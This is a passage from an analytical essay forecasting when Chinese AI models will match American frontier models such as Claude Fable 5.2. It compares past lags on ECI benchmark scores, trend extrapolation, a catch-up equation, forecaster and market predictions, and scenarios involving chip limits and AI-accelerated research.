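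Musk's 10 percent forecast is even harder to judge. If it was right, DeepMind still had a 90 percent chance of failing to build such a system by 2019. Under a forecast of 1 percent, the chance of failure was 99 percent, only 1.1 times as high, so the failure is very weak evidence that Musk's worry was exaggerated.

Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Schmidt used China's plan to argue that the US government should spend more on basic research and admit more foreign scientists. The government later restricted chip exports instead. If those controls lengthened the lag, Schmidt's forecast may have failed partly because policymakers took the threat seriously. Fear of a DeepMind monopoly may likewise have helped prevent one, since it led OpenAI's founders to start a rival company.

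Famous forecasts are also a poor sample of what people believed. Writers still quote Schmidt's line about 2020, 2025 and 2030 because it is memorable, while few recall the more cautious forecast from the same interview. Later accounts can also exaggerate the original lag. DW wrote in July 2026 that China had gone from up to five years behind to a few months behind, but China matched even GPT-3 in much less than five years. The lag has shrunk, though probably by less than the five-year figure suggests.

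### The claim about takeoff is still untested

Chinese laboratories' success at following American ones does not refute Bostrom, because the case he described, in which one project goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before its rivals begin, has not occurred. Because recent lags have been short, a takeoff would have to be quick for the leader to finish before its closest rival started. With a lag of three to eight months, a takeoff lasting several years would almost certainly involve more than one project.

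*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that even a slower takeoff might favour the leader. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes a "soft takeoff" as roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that pace, a seven-month lead would be worth about 6 to 58 years of industrial-era progress, as long as the follower's lag did not shrink too. Kokotajlo later judged one of the 2019 post's key arguments "importantly flawed" and revised it.

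The opposing view is that computing power limits how fast any project can take off. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* doubted a sudden takeoff for that reason, but agreed that if one happened, a country six months ahead could gain an overwhelming advantage overnight. RAND still treats it as an open question whether an early lead in AGI would last. It describes one view in which rivals invest and imitate until the lead erodes, as with past technologies, and another in which AGI lets the leader entrench its position permanently. The record since 2023 fits the first of these, but no leader in that period has had the kind of AI that the second is about.

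## Forecasting the lag from here

Forecasts of the lag are easiest to compare when they predict the same specific event, such as a Chinese model matching Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic released that model on 9 November 2026, and its ECI score of 174 was a record. A forecaster could assume that past lags will recur, extend a trend, work from the causes of the lag, or ask other forecasters.

All four approaches depend on where China stands now, which is uncertain. In Epoch AI's August table, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, scores 157.3, almost 17 points below Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October and has no ECI score yet. If it matches Fable 5.1 on ECI, as it does on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, it would score about 166. The gap could therefore be anywhere from about 8 to 17 points.

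### Assuming that the past range persists

Epoch AI's August scores contain ten completed matches since OpenAI released the first reasoning models:

| American frontier model | First Chinese model to match it | Time to match (months) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1, December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 3.8 |
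| o3, April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |

The median lag is 6.6 months and the range is 3.8 to 9.4. Added to Fable 5.2's release date, these lags put a Chinese match between March and August 2027, most likely in late May. The true range is probably a little longer, because no Chinese model in the table had yet matched the three newest American record holders, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5.

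In April 2025, a forecaster using this method to predict when o3 would be matched would have had one slow case (GPT-4, 14 months) and one fast one (the first reasoning models, a little over four months). Those two cases imply a date between August 2025 and June 2026. Kimi K2.5 arrived in January 2026, near the middle of that range, but a ten-month range is hard to miss. Epoch AI's seven-month average backward lag for 2023 through 2025 would have pointed to November 2025, more than two months too early, even though that average includes the period being forecast.

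The result also depends on what counts as a match. In Epoch AI's spring table, Kimi K2.5 scores higher than o3, 148.22 to 147.27, but under the one-point rule DeepSeek-V3.2 had already matched o3 in December 2025, a lag of seven and a half months.

### Extrapolating the trend

The best-known extrapolation is *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), which plotted how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. That lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after the post.

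On that day the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind on the Progress Index. The Intelligence Index is a different measure, but the forecast looks wrong on it too, because closed models led by 11 to 12 points the next day. The forecast had looked much better in October, when K3.1 Pro ranked second on the Intelligence Index.

Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, had offered the date half-jokingly and had also given the best argument against it. Across 18 benchmarks from the same source, the average lag had been almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but most other lags had grown moderately. A forecast that the average would stay just under five months would have missed by less than two months instead of three.

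Other trend lines through similar data differ on whether China eventually overtakes the United States. scaling01 fitted curves to the two countries' scores rather than to the lag, and projected that China would pass the United States on the Intelligence Index in late 2027. On the ECI, the fitted curves never cross.

The margins of error on such forecasts are also too narrow. scaling01's trend for China as a whole projected that it would reach 161, Mythos Preview's assumed score, in March 2027, with a 90 percent band from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The trend for Moonshot alone gave a band from 7 November to 22 February. If K3.1 Pro scores close to 166, Moonshot passed 161 on 23 October, before either band began. The bands reflect uncertainty about the slope of the line and make little allowance for one unusually good model.

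For o3, extrapolation errs in the other direction. The best Chinese score rose by almost 19 points a year between November 2023 and January 2025. Extending that trend from DeepSeek-R1 puts Chinese models at o3's level in June 2025, seven months before they reached it. A line drawn only from September 2024 to R1 reaches that level on about 15 April 2025, the day before OpenAI released o3. R1 was a large jump, and Chinese scores rose much more slowly after it.

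For Fable 5.2, the starting point matters about as much as the slope. Chinese scores rose by about 12 points a year from R1 to Kimi K3, but by about 20 a year from Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K3:

| Starting point | At 12 points a year | At 20 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (157 in July 2026) | December 2027, after 13 months | May 2027, after 6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (166 in October 2026, if equal to Fable 5.1) | June 2027, after 7 months | March 2027, after 4 months |

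One missing benchmark score therefore accounts for up to half a year of uncertainty.

### Building the lag from its causes

The catch-up equation can also give a date. The leader gains s points a month, and the follower gains a points from its own research plus a share δ of the gap. If the gap is G₀ when the leader releases the named model, then after t months the follower has gained

st + (G₀ − G\*)(1 − e^(−δt)), where G\* = (s − a)/δ.

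The follower matches the model when its gain equals G₀. For the imaginary follower that gets half its progress from its own research and absorbs a twelfth of the gap each month, s is 1.17 points a month and G\* is 7 points, given the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. If K3.1 Pro scores 166, G₀ is 8, and the follower gains those 8 points and matches the model after 6.5 months.

The estimate is almost the same for a follower that only copies (6.3 months) as for one that does most of its own research (6.7 months). If K3.1 Pro scores only 162, which is plausible because Kimi K3 looked weaker on the ECI than on other indexes, the three estimates range from 7.3 to 9.2 months. The method therefore points to a match between May and August 2027.

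The equation would have predicted a six-month lag for o3, since R1 was 7.3 points behind when o3 came out. The actual lag was 9.4 months. The equation describes smooth progress, so it could not have predicted that Chinese scores would stall in late 2025. The version based on computing power alone errs toward longer lags, giving 9 to 14 months.

This method predicts dates no better than the past range does, but forecasters can also use it to answer conditional questions. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and the help that American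 models give to Chinese researchers. If forecasters can estimate these parts, they can use the equation to predict how the lag would change if one part shrank, which they can't do with the past range.

### Asking forecasters

Few forecasters have publicly predicted when China will match a particular model. The closest forecasts come from the forecasting group Sentinel. In April 2026, its forecasters' average estimate for the arrival of an open model with the capabilities of Claude Mythos was 15 December 2026, with a 90 percent range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73 percent chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027, with individual estimates from 65 to 80 percent. Their main doubt was whether China could get enough chips.

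Both forecasts seem to have been good, if slightly cautious. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, about six weeks before the average date, and the model would easily exceed 160 if it equals Fable 5.1. The April forecast implied a lag of 8.3 months from the announcement of Mythos Preview. With the same lag, a model matching Fable 5.2 would arrive in mid-July 2027.

Other questions measure something else, and their resolution rules matter more than their probabilities:

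| Question | Forecast | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: months from the first Western model trained with 10²⁶ operations to the first Chinese one | Median 11.6, middle half 6.6–16.1 (14 forecasters) | Training compute |
| Metaculus: a frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81 percent (37 forecasters), resolved yes | A judgement of what counts as "frontier" |
| Polymarket: a Chinese company has the best model on 31 December 2026 | 8 percent in May 2026 | Sole first place on the Arena leaderboard |
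| Manifold: a Chinese model beats o3's first FrontierMath score in 2025 | 23 percent | A score above 25.2 percent, verified by Epoch AI |

Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) closed in January 2025 and is still unresolved. It measures a lag in training compute, which can differ widely from a lag in capability. Epoch AI's speculative estimates of training compute are 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two months later. By these estimates, Qwen3-Max used about a thirtieth of the compute, yet it was only 3 points behind Grok 4 on the August scores.

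By contrast, the Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027?* resolved yes, although no Chinese model with an ECI score has ever led the index. "Frontier" there probably means close to the best rather than the best.

The Polymarket rule is much stricter. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, a tie for first place doesn't count. China could match every American model within six months and still never satisfy the rule. The market price is also weak evidence, because Orrery's page of the same name recorded no trades in 24 hours and only about $11,200 of liquidity. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard, and required the result to cover broad ability and survive routine updates. K3.1 Pro came close in October, when it placed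 second on the Intelligence Index.

Manifold's *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math* has the clearest resolution rule, because it specifies the test, the score and who judges the result. Another Manifold market, with only 15 traders, gave a 74 percent chance that open models would remain at least a year behind. A commenter objected that they had not been a year behind since at least early 2024, and the record supports this. A market with few traders can show a high probability even when the question rests on a false premise.

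Individual experts have a mixed record. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would match American models during 2025, but the level gap in December was more than 8 points. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), published the same spring, was more accurate. It put the lag at three to six months, and the backward lag on Epoch AI's scores was 4.7 months on the day of publication. It also said China might lead at times and in some sectors but was unlikely to take a lasting lead over the United States by 2030.

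People who build models tend to expect American companies to stay ahead. TheWhiteBox reports that the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 percent or less. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that American closed models will draw clearly ahead, partly because training increasingly relies on feedback from real users, and the leaders have more users. It describes the fact that this had not happened by mid-2026 as surprising.

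### How the four methods compare

| Method | When China matches Fable 5.2 | Result on earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| Past range | March to August 2027 | Right for o3, but with a very wide range |
| Trend | March to December 2027 | Seven months or more too early for o3, three months too early for 3 December 2026, probably too late for Mythos Preview |
| Causes | May to August 2027 | Three months too early for o3 |
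| Forecasters | About July 2027, from Sentinel's implied lag | About six weeks too late for Mythos-level open models |

The past range deserves the most weight for a plain forecast because it uses ten cases and assumes the least. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it seems, since they all use the same few years of data. None of them would give much warning of a change in conditions, and the most important possible change is AI starting to greatly speed up AI research.

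### When AI speeds up the leader's research

Gan models this case directly. Capability F runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's capability, F_B, changes according to

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · 10^(F_B) + δ(F − F_B).

The first term is the follower's own research, and the second is what it absorbs from the leader. Computing power doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because quadrupling the compute doubles research speed. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace.

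At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, spending about 15 of them on the first half of the scale. The follower starts six months and 0.058 points behind. When the leader reaches 1, the level at which its AI outperforms every human scientist, Gan's equations put the follower at about 0.36, which the leader passed just under five months earlier. The lag has shrunk by more than a month, which looks reassuring, but the gap in points has grown elevenfold.

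Gan mainly examines whether two countries could keep an agreement to pause before that point. To deter cheating, inspections must be likely enough to catch a secret programme before it succeeds. In Gan's example, if the follower would need w months to catch up, inspections must be able to uncover cheating at an average rate of 0.383/w times a month. Neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056, so w must be at least 6.9 months. Growing computing power shortens w during the pause and pushes it below that limit after 18.9 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, this would happen after 10.9 months. With matched safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable to both sides, it would happen after 25.5 months.

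These dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration, but the direction of the result is more robust. Making the leader's run from 0 to 1 twice as long moved the 18.9-month limit by less than a week.

Acceleration could lengthen the lag in months too. The leader gets the best AI researchers first and can use them before release, while rivals can't distil them. scaling01 suspects that American companies were already holding back stronger models in July 2026, and adds that their more thorough safety testing may hide another month of lead. If AI does the research, chips can also substitute for human researchers, which favours the country with more chips.

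The case for a shorter lag starts with followers' dependence on the leader. A wider gap gives them more to absorb, as in Gan's equation, and Chinese developers can use American models to write code and plan experiments. mtslive therefore argues in *America First* that slowing American laboratories would probably also slow open models elsewhere. If so, speeding up American laboratories should speed up those models too.

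Past experience supports this second view, since China's lag fell after the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. But that acceleration coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which were unusually quick to copy. If a laboratory's advantage came from running thousands of AI researchers on its own chips, that advantage would be harder to copy, even if everybody knew how it worked.

### Three scenarios for Fable 5.2

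Each scenario changes the terms of the catch-up equation and applies them to the same three imaginary followers. Under present conditions, the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, and Chinese laboratories research and absorb at their recent rates. In the tighter-limits scenario, absorption halves and the follower's own research slows by a quarter, roughly the slowdown that losing 44 percent of its research compute would cause in Gan's model. In the faster-research scenario, the frontier rises by 28 points a year, while the follower's own research and absorption rates stay the same.

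| Scenario | Calculated time to match, from a gap of 8 points | From a gap of 12 points | Forecast range | American lead on the day of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 6.3–6.7 months | 7.3–9.2 months | 5–10 months (April to September 2027) | 7–11 points |
| Tighter chip and distillation limits | 9.3–9.7 months | 11.3–13.0 months | 8–15 months (July 2027 to February 2028) | 11–15 points |
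| Faster research inside leading laboratories | 4.9–6.1 months | 5.7–8.2 months | 4–9 months (March to August 2027) | 11–19 points |

The forecast ranges add a month or two at each end because companies release models at irregular intervals. They are judgements, meant to contain the outcome about four times in five if the assumptions hold. The last column comes from the calculation alone.

If research at the frontier speeds up, China will match Fable 5.2 sooner but will be further behind the best American model at that time. Time to match is therefore a poor warning signal for this scenario.

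An ECI score for K3.1 Pro would narrow the forecast under present conditions more than any other single observation. A score near 166 would favour a match by June, and one near 162, July or later. A Chinese model scoring above 170 before the end of March would suggest that even the early end of the range is too late.

The first real test of tighter limits comes on 17 February 2027, when foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies will need licences under the November chip rule. If Moonshot and Z.ai lose much of their rented compute and their next flagships are delayed past the middle of the year, the longer range becomes the better forecast. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months under such pressure. A strong Kimi K4 in spring would be strong evidence against this scenario.

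Limits on absorption may matter more than limits on chips. In Gan's simulations, a halted leader stays ahead for 12 months. Halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to that lead, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5. Interconnects, however, does not expect changes to distillation to decide the balance. It expects Chinese laboratories to run into funding trouble first, possibly in late 2026, with the effect on their models visible three to nine months later. A failed funding round would therefore signal a longer lag before any benchmark did.

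The main sign of faster research would be a faster rise in the American frontier. The best American model would score about 181 in May 2027 at the usual pace, and about 188 at double that pace. The frontier rose by about 11.5 points between June and November 2026, counting from Fable 5's August score of 162.5. That is about twice the usual rate, but three releases from one company are too few to establish a new trend. A score above 185 by May would make the faster scenario more likely than not, and the gap in points would then be more informative than the lag in months.

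Tighter limits and faster research could also happen at the same time. Starting from a gap of 8 points, the same calculation then gives a match after seven to nine months, close to the historical average. By then the American frontier would have moved 17 to 20 points further.
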